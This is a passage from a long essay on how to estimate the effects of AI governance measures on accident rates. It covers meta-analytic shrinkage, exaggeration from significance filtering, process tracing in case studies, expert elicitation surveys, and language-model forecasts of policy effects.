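This calculation also counts methodological errors as real variation. If the conflicting estimates for Responsible Care had come from separate studies, τ would have been large even though there was only one programme with one true effect.

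A confidence interval for the average effect narrows as studies accumulate. A prediction interval, which is the range in which the true effect in a new place will probably lie, stays wide if effects vary widely between places. If the mean effect is a 10% reduction in accidents and the standard deviation of true effects between places (τ) is 10 points, a 95% prediction interval runs from about a 10% increase to a 30% reduction, even if researchers know the mean and τ exactly. The rule could therefore increase accidents in about one new place in six, even if a hundred more studies showed that it reduces them on average.

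### Correcting a surprising result

Suppose one of these ten studies found a 40% reduction. Its result contains information about its own site, but so do the other nine, because they show what effects are normal for this rule. Shrinkage combines the two:

pooled estimate = mean + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (study estimate − mean)

Here the mean is 10, τ is 10, s is 15 and the study's estimate is 40. The fraction in brackets is 100 / (100 + 225) = 0.31, so the pooled estimate is 10 + 0.31 × 30, or about 19%. This is the best guess of how much the rule reduced accidents at that site, and it is about half the reduction the study found. Its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 35%, compared with 11% to 69% for the study alone.

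The formula gives more weight to precise studies. With a standard error of 5 instead of 15, the same 40% would shrink only to 34%. If τ were 0, the pooled estimate would be 10% whatever the study found, because any departure from the average would be due to chance.

The result depends on which studies are used to calculate the mean. The estimate for a press release campaign might be shrunk towards the average for publicity measures or the average for all safety regulation, and these averages could be very different. The formula also assumes that the 40% study's result differs from the others only because of chance and its true effect. If the companies in that study had volunteered because they were about to improve anyway, shrinkage would reduce the error but not remove it.

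### Why impressive results are usually exaggerated

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give a method for calculating how much small studies with significant results overstate an effect. They define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign.

Suppose the true reduction is 10% and the standard error is again 15 points. An estimated reduction then has to exceed 29% to be significant, so any significant reduction overstates the true effect about threefold or more. The study has about a 10% chance of producing a significant result. Significant estimates average about 36 points in size (an exaggeration ratio of 3.6), and about 4% of them are increases in accidents.

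Large studies exaggerate effects much less. Gelman and Carlin calculate that with 80% power, statistically significant estimates are on average only 12% too large. Exaggeration becomes serious when power falls below 50%, and significant estimates often have the wrong sign when it falls below 10%.

A study of 2,972 Americans found that the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference. But other research suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 percentage point, and the study's standard error was 3.3 points. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result would overstate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. Nearly 3,000 people were far too few to measure such a small effect.

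Publication bias makes this worse. If 100 teams studied the rule with the 10% effect, about ten would find a significant reduction. If journals published only those ten, the average published estimate would be about 36%, and nine of the ten would probably fall between 29% and 45%. Shrinkage would not help, because it would pull each estimate towards an average that is much too high. Readers would see consistent evidence of a large effect and could even conclude that τ was small, because the journals had removed the variation by rejecting the other 90 studies.

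Calculating the exaggeration ratio requires a guess at the true effect from outside the study, even though the study was meant to measure that effect. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), Gelman wrote that he recommends these tools to others but would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this because the original article recommends the calculations quite forcefully. Still, the warning that statistically significant estimates can exaggerate the true effect applies to any literature in which significance decides what gets published.

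Planning the analysis in advance gives some protection. Before looking at the real results of the OSHA lottery, Johnson and colleagues ran 500 simulations with made-up inspections, which could not have had any effect, and chose a model that reliably showed no effect. Anyone who cites their 9% estimate should also cite the 3% and 4% from the planned analysis.

### Do results carry over to new places?

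The largest test of this question comes from development programmes. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) found that effects varied a great deal within the same type of programme. Vivalt founded a non-profit, AidGrade, to collect evaluations of these programmes, and an early version of her work covered about 600 papers on 20 types.

An early version of *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* reports that after one study had found a significant positive effect, the next had only about a 32% chance of finding one too. The next study had a 61% chance of finding no significant effect and a 7% chance of finding a significant negative one.

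The 61% could be mostly noise. If every study had the same true effect and 32% power, 68% would find nothing significant. The 7% is harder to explain as noise, because with that power a programme that helped everywhere would produce a significant negative result less than once in 1,000 studies. So some programmes probably did harm in some places, unless the studies had errors that their standard errors did not reflect.

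Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after adjusting for sample size. Researchers often test a programme with a keen partner, hoping that a government will later expand it, but the effect may be smaller when the government runs it. The first studies of an AI safety measure could likewise overstate its wider effect if they covered companies that had volunteered to try it.

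Differences between studies explained an appreciable part of the variation in Vivalt's data, so a figure from a similar programme run by a similar organisation should be a better guide than the average across all studies.

### Measuring or borrowing

Effects vary, but less than the published figures suggest. Most estimates for inspections lie between 4% and 10%, and much of that range comes from the choice of analysis. The large differences in workplace safety come from how many workplaces a tool reaches and whether inspectors visit the workplaces where injuries happen. Some differences in effect are real, though. The two malpractice liability reforms that Currie and MacLeod studied moved complications in opposite directions, by much more than sampling error would explain. Nobody seems to have estimated τ for safety governance across industries.

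Suppose a government wants to know whether AI companies should have to report accidents to their investors. It could borrow the result from American mines, where a similar rule reduced injuries by 12%. Assume that 12% is also the average effect of such rules across industries, and that a rule is worth its cost if it reduces accidents by at least 5%. If τ is 2 points, the rule will almost certainly reduce AI accidents by between 8% and 16%, so the government can adopt it and a study would be a waste of money. If τ is 10 points, the effect could be anything from an 8% increase to a 32% reduction, and there is about a one in four chance that the rule isn't worth its cost. A study could then prevent an expensive mistake, but the figure from the mines is a poor guide when effects vary this much.

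So Barnard is right that high variation makes measuring more valuable. But it also makes evidence from other industries less useful for AI, and most of the evidence so far comes from them. High variation doesn't make an AI study more precise, either. If a study of a handful of AI companies had a standard error of 50 points and found 40% fewer accidents, the government would give that finding a weight of only about 4% when τ is 10. Its best guess would rise from 12% to 13%.

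## What can a case study show about the size of an effect?

A statistical study of a handful of AI companies would barely change anyone's best guess about how governance affects accident rates, so writers on AI governance often turn to case studies of other industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain alone. RAND studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to find ways to organise security at the companies developing the most advanced AI.

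Case studies are good at showing how a harm came about and which decision would have prevented it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to make developers get a regulator's approval for their most capable models, begins with a new liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, sold in the US in 1937. The manufacturer had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed over 100 people. The first laboratory to test for toxicity found the poison, so it is easy to see what a rule requiring such a test would have changed.

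Case studies can also help researchers decide what to count. Hatz describes work by Ortega, who studied incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation and recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they have to report. Otherwise, an apparent rise in incidents might mean only that companies had started reporting smaller ones.

### From a memo to a probability

Process tracing is a method for choosing between competing explanations of a single case. The researcher lists the explanations, works out what evidence would probably exist if each were true, and looks for that evidence in documents and interviews.

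Suppose accidents at a company fell by 30% after a new rule. The researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the rule contributed and that it didn't, so the prior probability is 0.5. The researcher then finds an internal memo in which a manager credits the rule. If the rule did contribute, the probability of finding such a memo is 0.6. If it didn't, the probability is 0.1, because managers sometimes credit the wrong thing. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability, called the posterior:

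(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86

The memo is strong evidence because it is six times as likely under one explanation as under the other. If the manager expected a regulator to read the memo, praise for the rule would be likely whether or not the rule worked. If the probability of such a memo when the rule didn't work were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the posterior would be only 0.6. A second memo by someone who had read the first would add almost no evidence.

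Other evidence is more useful for ruling an explanation out. If the rule contributed to the fall, the fall almost certainly began after the company started preparing for the rule (probability 0.95, say). A fall with some other cause might have begun before or after (0.5 for each). If we start again with a probability of 0.5 that the rule contributed, learning that the fall began before the preparation would lower that probability to 0.09, while learning that it began afterwards would raise it only to 0.66. Process tracers call this a hoop test, because an explanation must pass through the hoop to remain plausible, though passing adds little support.

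None of this evidence shows how many accidents the rule prevented, because "the rule contributed" could mean that it reduced accidents by 5% or that it was responsible for the whole 30% reduction.

| Effect of the rule | Probability before the memo | Probability of finding the memo | Probability after the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 5% reduction | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 30% reduction | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

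After the memo, the small and large effects are still equally likely. The expected reduction rises from about 9% to 15%, but both figures depend on the researcher's initial guess that a useful rule would prevent either 5% or 30% of accidents. If the guess had been 1% or 6%, the expected reduction after the same memo would be 3%. The memo could help distinguish between the two sizes only if managers were more likely to write it after a large effect, but a manager who has seen accidents fall by 30% usually doesn't know how much of the fall was due to the rule.

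Specialists in the method accept this limit. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, tested a version of the method on a teaching programme meant to improve girls' results at school. They describe their approach as a shift from "assessing impact" to "assessing confidence" about impact.

### How researchers choose their cases

Researchers often study an industry because it became very safe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for features shared by risk management frameworks in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and says that such frameworks have made nuclear energy and aviation "so safe". But suppose 40 industries had adopted the same framework, it had no effect, and a few became much safer for other reasons. A researcher who picked the four safest would find the framework in all of them and could wrongly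 credit it for their safety. Someone would discover the mistake only by also studying industries that had the framework and stayed dangerous, or became safe without it.

Choosing famous disasters as case studies creates a different bias. When a rule fails to prevent a disaster, an inquiry and several books document the failure, but the accidents the rule prevented in other years leave hardly any record.

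It is better to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* rated possible cases by their similarity to AI development and chose seven, then dropped one because there was too little information about it. That was unavoidable, but dramatic events usually leave the most information, so some of the bias probably remains.

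### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of new aircraft types. It calls the process remarkably successful because only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That accident rate is extremely low, but estimating the effect of certification also requires the rate without it, and no comparable airline flies uncertified airliners. Engines, navigation, pilot training and air traffic control also improved over the decades when certification was developing.

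The count is unreliable even as a measure of safety. It covers only the US, so it omits the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. In January 2025, after *Certified Safe* came out, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people and making the total more than thirty times as large.

The sulfanilamide disaster led Congress to pass a law in 1938 that made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The case makes it very plausible that the law prevented some poisonings, but it doesn't show how often they would have happened without the law. The law would have saved twenty times as many lives if it prevented one such disaster a year rather than one every twenty years. A full comparison would also have to count patients who died waiting for a useful drug to be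 approved.

The third favourite example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the self-regulatory body that King and Lenox also held up as an example. American nuclear companies founded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors spend two weeks at each plant about every 18 months. It shares the results with the other members, so the chief executives of the worst plants have to face their peers at an annual meeting. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Claims Journal (2010) reported that a White House commission might propose a similar body for oil companies. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation, where they say industry consortia were "key to improving safety outcomes".

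INPO may well have made plants safer, but there are no American plants outside it to compare with its members. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, points out that INPO inspected every American plant and that a plant outside it would have found insurance almost impossible to get. Researchers could still compare the years before and after Three Mile Island, but the federal regulator tightened its own rules after the same accident, so that comparison would not separate INPO's effect from the regulator's.

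The reasons for INPO's success are just as hard to separate. James Ellis, a former head of the institute, lists five: the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability and independence. Nobody can tell from a single case which of the five an AI version could do without. INPO also gives plants numerical grades, which researchers could use to check whether plants with better grades went on to have fewer incidents, but it keeps its assessments confidential.

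### Responsible Care in 1994

An early case study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, is a fair test of the case study method because statisticians later evaluated the same code. For *Policing Pollution* (1994), Gunningham interviewed over 40 people in Australia, including company staff, regulators and community representatives, and about a third as many in the US.

Gunningham diagnosed a collective action problem. Large, well-known companies wanted the code to work because a disaster at any chemical plant would damage them all. Small companies had less reputation to lose and less money to spend, and an association representing many of them had already pulled out. Every company that spent money on safety risked losing business to a competitor that had signed the code and ignored it. Companies reported their own compliance, which made the code easy to ignore. When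 the Australian trade association asked members whether they had an employee trained in Responsible Care, more than half said yes, although no suitable training course existed in the country.

Government officials also told him that the Australian association had spent years blocking a regulation that would have given workers information about hazardous substances. It persuaded an agency to make providing the information voluntary, then offered to collect it itself and share it confidentially with emergency services, poison centres and safety authorities. Comparing members with non-members would not have revealed this lobbying. It supports the suspicion that an industry with a voluntary code may use the code to hold off stricter laws, although the association might have lobbied just as hard without one.

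A policymaker would have learned much less about accidents. A few figures appear in the footnotes. In one, the association claims that lost-time injuries, those that keep someone off work, had become 30% less frequent in three years, and that transport accidents had fallen by about as much. Members had reported the numbers themselves, and there was no comparison group. If injury rates in similar industries had fallen by 10% over the same period, the estimated effect would be a 22% reduction, and if they had fallen by 30%, it would be zero. Another footnote cites a 1990 survey in which the Australian chemical industry had 9.4 recordable injuries per 1,000 employees, against 46.2 in manufacturing. But the code had reached Australia only the year before, so most of that gap probably had other causes. More interviews would not have settled the question, because the people who doubted the programme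 could rarely offer more than anecdotes.

Later evidence fits his forecasts fairly well. He thought the code was unlikely to improve the industry's environmental performance substantially, and later studies of pollution support this. He also expected that outside verification alone would be "nothing more than moral suasion". Compulsory certification later had no detectable effect on accidents, although the data were too limited to confirm this forecast.

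The interviews can cast doubt on extreme estimates of the effect's size. Gunningham cites a 1992 survey in which fewer than 40% of the American industry's employees said they were fully familiar with Responsible Care. It is hard to believe that a programme so few employees knew well prevented 69% of serious accidents, the highest of the later estimates. But the interviews can't help anyone judge whether it prevented 30%, 10% or none.

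### When a case is enough

Some effects are so large and sudden that nobody needs a statistical study to see them. If an industry averages 20 accidents a year and they occur independently, chance alone would produce 15 or fewer in about one year in six. A year with two or fewer would occur by chance less than once in a million years. If the count fell to two just after a ban, the researcher would only have to rule out other explanations from around the same time, and a case study is suited to that.

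The drug thalidomide, for example, caused birth defects in thousands of children in countries where it was on sale. *Certified Safe* gives a figure of 17 for the US, where an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. The difference is far too large to be chance, and the refusal explains it. But the case is evidence for the 1938 law Kelsey was working under, not for the stricter law Congress passed in response in 1962. The result may also be partly due to Kelsey herself, since the 1938 law gave the agency only 60 days to turn a drug down, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let thalidomide through.

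Most effects that economists have measured in other industries are much smaller, often between 5% and 15%. Nobody could detect a 10% reduction in accidents by studying one company closely, even with excellent access.

A case study can be better at showing that a measure did nothing. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. One change at one company gives a statistician little data, but a researcher with access to staff and meeting minutes could ask whether the pledge had ever delayed a release or changed a test. If nobody could name a decision it had affected, its removal probably didn't make accidents more likely. The main doubt would be whether staff had quietly avoided plans they knew the pledge would rule out.

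A single failure can also refute a claim that something always works. Hatz describes Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which lost important secrets to Soviet spies despite its tight security. Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until the last moment, counting on secrecy to keep rivals far behind. That argument doesn't require an average leak rate across many projects. Barnard and Robertson are interested in statistics, but they also ask for a case study of a self-regulatory body that plausibly reduced accidents, to find out how it did so.

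### Using cases to check a statistical result

Researchers can combine the two methods. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of Humphreys and Jacobs's book *Integrated Inferences*, applies the same rule for updating probabilities to correlations and to evidence from process tracing. Suppose a difference-in-differences study estimates that a rule reduced accidents by 20%, but the researcher thinks there is an even chance that the whole difference arose because the companies under the rule were about to replace old equipment anyway. The best guess is then a 10% reduction. If a memo like the one above raises the probability that the rule was responsible to 0.86, the best guess becomes 17%, but the 20% estimate itself still comes from the accident rates.

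Interviews can also test assumptions that accident data can't. The 69% estimate for Responsible Care, for example, depends on the assumption that pollution rules did not directly make plants safer. A researcher could visit plants that faced the same rules but never joined the program, and ask whether installing the new equipment had led managers to review safety as well.

Starting from a dataset also makes it easier to choose cases fairly. A researcher can draw some at random and add a few that the statistics explain badly, such as workplaces where injuries rose after an inspection. Interviews at these workplaces can reveal a bad comparison, but they do little to sharpen an estimate that is imprecise because accidents are rare. Interviewing chemical plant auditors, for instance, would hardly have narrowed the interval for the effect of certification.

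## How well do experts predict the effects of policies?

Case studies rarely produce a numerical estimate of a policy's effect, but experts can give one for any policy, even before it takes effect. These estimates are useful only if they tend to be close to the effects that researchers later measure. Researchers have no measured effects of AI governance to compare with expert estimates, so the best evidence about experts' accuracy comes from other subjects.

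### What AI experts agree on

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, and 51 responded. For the average statement, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly and 4.6% disagreed. Third-party audits of models and risk assessments before release each had 98% support. Even the most disputed practice, avoiding sudden jumps in capability, drew only 16.2% disagreement.

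These answers concern what companies should do, not how much good it would do. An expert may favour audits because they are cheap, or because the public deserves to know what a company is releasing, without expecting them to prevent many accidents. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey, or about 15 seconds per rating, which is too little time to estimate a policy's effect. Those who worked at AI companies agreed more strongly than academics did, possibly because some of the statements described what the companies were already doing.

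Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked more directly about effects. They had 76 experts rate how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors and harmful bias. Agreement was highest for safety incident reporting, at 70% to 91% depending on the risk. It was 62% to 87% for third-party audits before release, and 59% to 79% for governance structures such as board risk committees and internal audit teams, which resemble two of the layers in the White House accord.

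The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. Their ratings of boards and auditors therefore provide little evidence about the accord, which is voluntary. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may have made the measures look more effective than they would be in practice. Only a quarter of the people approached completed the survey, and people from industry made up 17.2% of those approached but only 7.9% of respondents. The researchers had also selected the 27 measures partly because experts had recommended similar ones before, so some of the agreement was to be expected.

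The more basic limitation is that the surveys record how many experts think a measure works, not how many accidents they think it prevents. Suppose 90% of experts think measure A works, and all of them believe it prevents 2% of accidents. Only 55% think measure B works, but they believe it prevents half of all accidents. If the remaining experts expect no effect, the average expected reduction is 1.8% for A and 27.5% for B, yet A scores much higher in a survey of agreement. Two experts can also give the same answer when one expects a 3% reduction and the other expects 60%. Neither survey produced a rate ratio for any measure, and Uuk and colleagues call for data on changes in incident rates.

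### Risk with and without safeguards

More recent projects have collected probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds where experts see each other's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts estimated how much harm 24 AI risks might cause over the next five years. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

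The experts estimated each probability twice, first for a world with no additional AI safeguards and then for one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Dividing the second probability by the first gives something that looks like a rate ratio.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Ratio |
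|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

A government could not use these ratios to choose a policy, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations undefined and did not ask which safeguards would work. One expert may have imagined compulsory audits and another an international treaty. The average severity rating fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. This similarity could come more from a general belief that safeguards help than from detailed knowledge of what works against each risk.

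The averages may also hide very different opinions. Suppose one expert out of ten thinks mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 30%, while the other nine put it at 5% either way. The panel's average falls from 10.5% to 7.5%, a ratio of 0.71, although nine of the ten expect no effect. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the extreme outcomes. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities under business as usual, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't measure how much the experts disagree, and the true risk could easily lie outside it.

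*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts by 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both groups also estimated the risk under different mitigation scenarios. The difference between two such forecasts is an estimate of how much the safeguards would reduce the risk.

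But such an estimate is almost impossible to check. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. A decade without one would therefore do little to show which figure was right, let alone whether a safeguard had made the difference.

### Forecasts checked against trials

Experts' forecasts are easier to judge where researchers run many trials. A nudge is a small change in how people encounter a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter, and some governments have "nudge units" that test them. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 randomised trials with 23 million participants, including every trial run by two of the largest American units. These nudges raised take-up of whatever the government was promoting by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or 8.0%, compared with 8.7 points, or 33.4%, in trials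 published in academic journals.

Someone who knew about nudges only from journals would therefore expect about six times the effect the units achieved. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge used.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked academics and practitioners to predict the results of the nudge units' trials. In their 2020 working paper, they report that most forecasters overestimated the effects but that nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated. This is probably because practitioners see the disappointing trials as well as the published ones. If so, experience makes people accurate when it includes regular feedback from all trials, including the failures. AI governance experts have had no such feedback. Their expectations come largely from theory and from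 industries known for their safety, so they are probably more like the academics who overestimated nudges.

Knowing a subject well may not be enough to predict accurately either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomised trial that Active Site ran in 2025. The trial tested how access to language models affected people's skill at laboratory biology. Superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology.

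After the participants had seen the result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved much closer together. They may have learned something, or some of them may have deferred to the others. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The trial can't test whether an improvement in skill would raise the risk of an outbreak that much, which is the question that matters most for policy.

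Both tests are only indirect evidence about AI governance, because neither involved accidents. Their outcomes were take-up and laboratory skill, which researchers can measure within months. But if experts are often wrong about frequent outcomes in fields with many trials, there is little reason to expect them to do better at predicting how AI governance affects rare accidents, where there have been no trials.

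### How to ask better questions

Researchers call the structured collection of expert judgment elicitation, and its methods are now much better than the agreement scale. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one of them, the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the evidence alone and makes a first estimate, with written reasons. The group then discusses the points on which its members disagree most. Each expert makes a second estimate, without having to change their mind or agree with the group, and the organisers combine these second estimates.

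For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies within that range. The probability matters because people mean different things by "plausible". A range of 5% to 40% from someone who is 90% sure of it implies much less uncertainty than the same range from someone who is 50% sure. The method is demanding, and in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of ransomware attacks required 50 such estimates from each of nine experts.

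The same method could produce a rate ratio for an AI measure if the question states the counterfactual. An expert who expects accidents to fall by 25% at companies under a new rule and by 10% elsewhere should answer 25% if asked how much accidents will fall at those companies, but about 17% if asked how much the rule will reduce them. If half the panel answers the first question and half the second, the organisers will wrongly conclude that the experts disagree about the rule's effect.

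Conditional forecasts can also mislead because governments often pass laws when they are already worried. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI is fairly safe, with a 0.2% annual risk of disaster, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous, with a 2% annual risk. A law would halve the risk in either case. The government has a 10% chance of passing it if AI seems safe and a 60% chance if AI seems dangerous. An expert who knows all this should forecast an annual risk of 0.64% if the law passes and 0.38% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, but a reader who compared them would think the law made a disaster more likely, because the law is more likely to pass if AI is dangerous. The organisers can avoid this problem by telling experts to imagine that a lottery decides whether the law passes.

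Averaging usually helps, because experts' errors partly cancel. If a rule really prevents 10% of accidents and three experts guess 0%, 15% and 30%, their average of 15% is off by 5 points, while their individual errors are 10, 5 and 20. But averaging can't remove an error that they all share. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the error in an average of n experts is:

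σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If one expert's typical error (σ) is 20 points and the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average prediction of a panel of ten has a typical error of 14.8 points, and that of a panel of a thousand has 14.1. Experts who have read the same papers and attended the same conferences probably do share many of their errors. If so, adding one expert from a different field to the panel of ten would reduce its error more than adding 990 from the same field.

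The organisers can also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. An expert who gives 80% intervals should capture the truth about eight times in ten. Ten questions aren't enough to show whether an expert is well calibrated, because even one who is would capture six or fewer about 12% of the time. For AI governance, the questions could come from other industries. Experts who hadn't seen the results could estimate how much random inspections reduced injuries at American workplaces, or what happened in mines whose owners had to tell investors about their safety records. Someone who guessed 50% for the mines, where the estimate was 12%, might also overestimate the effect of AI auditors. But the measured effects are uncertain too, so a single miss could be the study's error and not the expert's.

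### Simulated policies

Language models can answer as many questions as researchers ask, and in 2026 several teams used them to assess policies. The results mean very different things because the teams checked the models against different standards.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) started with short stories about harm from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. A language model rewrote each story as if a chosen set of policies were in force, and another model rated how severe the harm was in both versions. When the researchers ignored cost and public preference, the best sets contained 11 policies on average and lowered severity by 1.76 points on a five-point scale.

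That figure shows how much less serious the harm seems in the new story. If the model that rewrites the story assumes that warning labels stop manipulation, the severity rating will fall whether or not real labels would work. Barnett and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of ordinary people and found a correlation of 0.79 for severity, so the model is a fair guide to how the public would rate a story. They say that the method measures perceived rather than actual reductions in harm, and they recommend it for choosing which policies to study further. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly a proposal emphasises goals such as safety or national security, and it also states that the tool doesn't assess effectiveness.

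*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions with the public record on whether a proposal would be adopted, which groups it would affect, and whether it would help or harm each group. On adoption, the best forecast not contaminated by later information scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. That was only slightly better than a simple rule that used only the jurisdiction, which scored 0.86. A model that saw only the text of the proposal scored 0.80.

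The best score for predicting whether a policy would help or harm each group, before any special training, was 0.77, on a different measure of accuracy. Even if a model got every direction right, its answers wouldn't distinguish a rule that prevents 2% of accidents from one that prevents half. Le and colleagues had reason to want a stricter test than plausibility. They cite a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people or institutions, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone.

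*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the human panel with language models and compares their estimates with results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and with human experts' estimates. The benchmarks do test the models' accuracy, but on what AI systems can do, not on what a policy prevents. Agreement with human experts would show that models can reproduce a panel's judgment at much lower cost, but if the panel was too optimistic, the models would be too.

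### Predicting measured effects

A few projects have scored models' predictions against estimates of what a policy or programme caused. In *No Note Is an Island* (2026), language models and 12 people familiar with Weibo Annotations, a fact-checking system on a Chinese social network, predicted the outcomes of five policy changes. The researchers used data from before each change to estimate what activity would have been without it, then labelled the outcome as increased, decreased or stable.

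This has the right structure because the comparison is with a counterfactual. But the researchers counted any difference of up to 20% as stable. Most measured effects of safety rules are smaller than that, so a useful rule would get the same label as a useless one. The answers counted as correct are also estimates, and would be wrong if something else had changed activity at the same time. All 40 questions were about the same five changes, so they are much weaker evidence than questions about 40 separate policies would be.

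The most impressive results come from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The models predicted the size of each effect without internet access. Vivalt used only results that became public after each model's training data ended, so that the models couldn't recall the answers. The main sample contained 1,459 effects from 36 papers.

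Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so that effects on different outcomes, such as income and school attendance, could be compared. The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 effects. Using the average effect in the other papers as the prediction gave a median error of 0.082. After an adjustment for chance error in the trials, the model's average squared error was 55% lower than that of the simple average. Its 80% intervals contained the result about 80% of the time and were wider for effects that were harder to predict, something few human panels have shown.

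These results weaken the case for some new studies. Vivalt asks what researchers gain from trials whose results a model can already predict well. A forecast may be accurate enough to act on when a programme resembles many earlier ones.

Safety measures are a harder case, because an error that is small in standard deviations can be large relative to the rate of a rare event. Suppose 2% of sites have an accident each year. The standard deviation of the outcome (1 for an accident, 0 for none) is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14. An error of 0.053 standard deviations is then about 7 accidents per 1,000 site-years, or 37% of all accidents. A rule that prevented a tenth of accidents would have an effect of only 0.014 standard deviations. A forecast of no effect would be off by the same amount, so it would look excellent despite missing the entire benefit. The model might make smaller errors when the outcome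 is rare, but Vivalt's overall figures can't show whether it does.

Models also have less evidence to learn from about AI governance than about the subjects of these trials. Economists have published thousands of trials on schools, jobs and cash payments. To predict the effect of embedded evaluators at AI companies, a model would have to extrapolate from evidence on mines, factories and nuclear plants, as human experts do. It would also repeat the exaggerations in the published research unless it learned to correct for them. Asking the same model a thousand times wouldn't help much, because its answers share the same training data and mistakes.

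A forecast from a good model or a well-run panel is a sensible starting estimate, and researchers can later combine it with accident data, just as they shrink a surprising result towards an average. But it is still a judgment, however precise it looks. If a model predicted in 2026 that embedded evaluators would reduce accidents by 12%, the prediction would be the same whether the evaluators went on to prevent half of all accidents or none, because it contains no information about what happened after they started work.

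## Can AI accidents be counted well enough to measure an effect?

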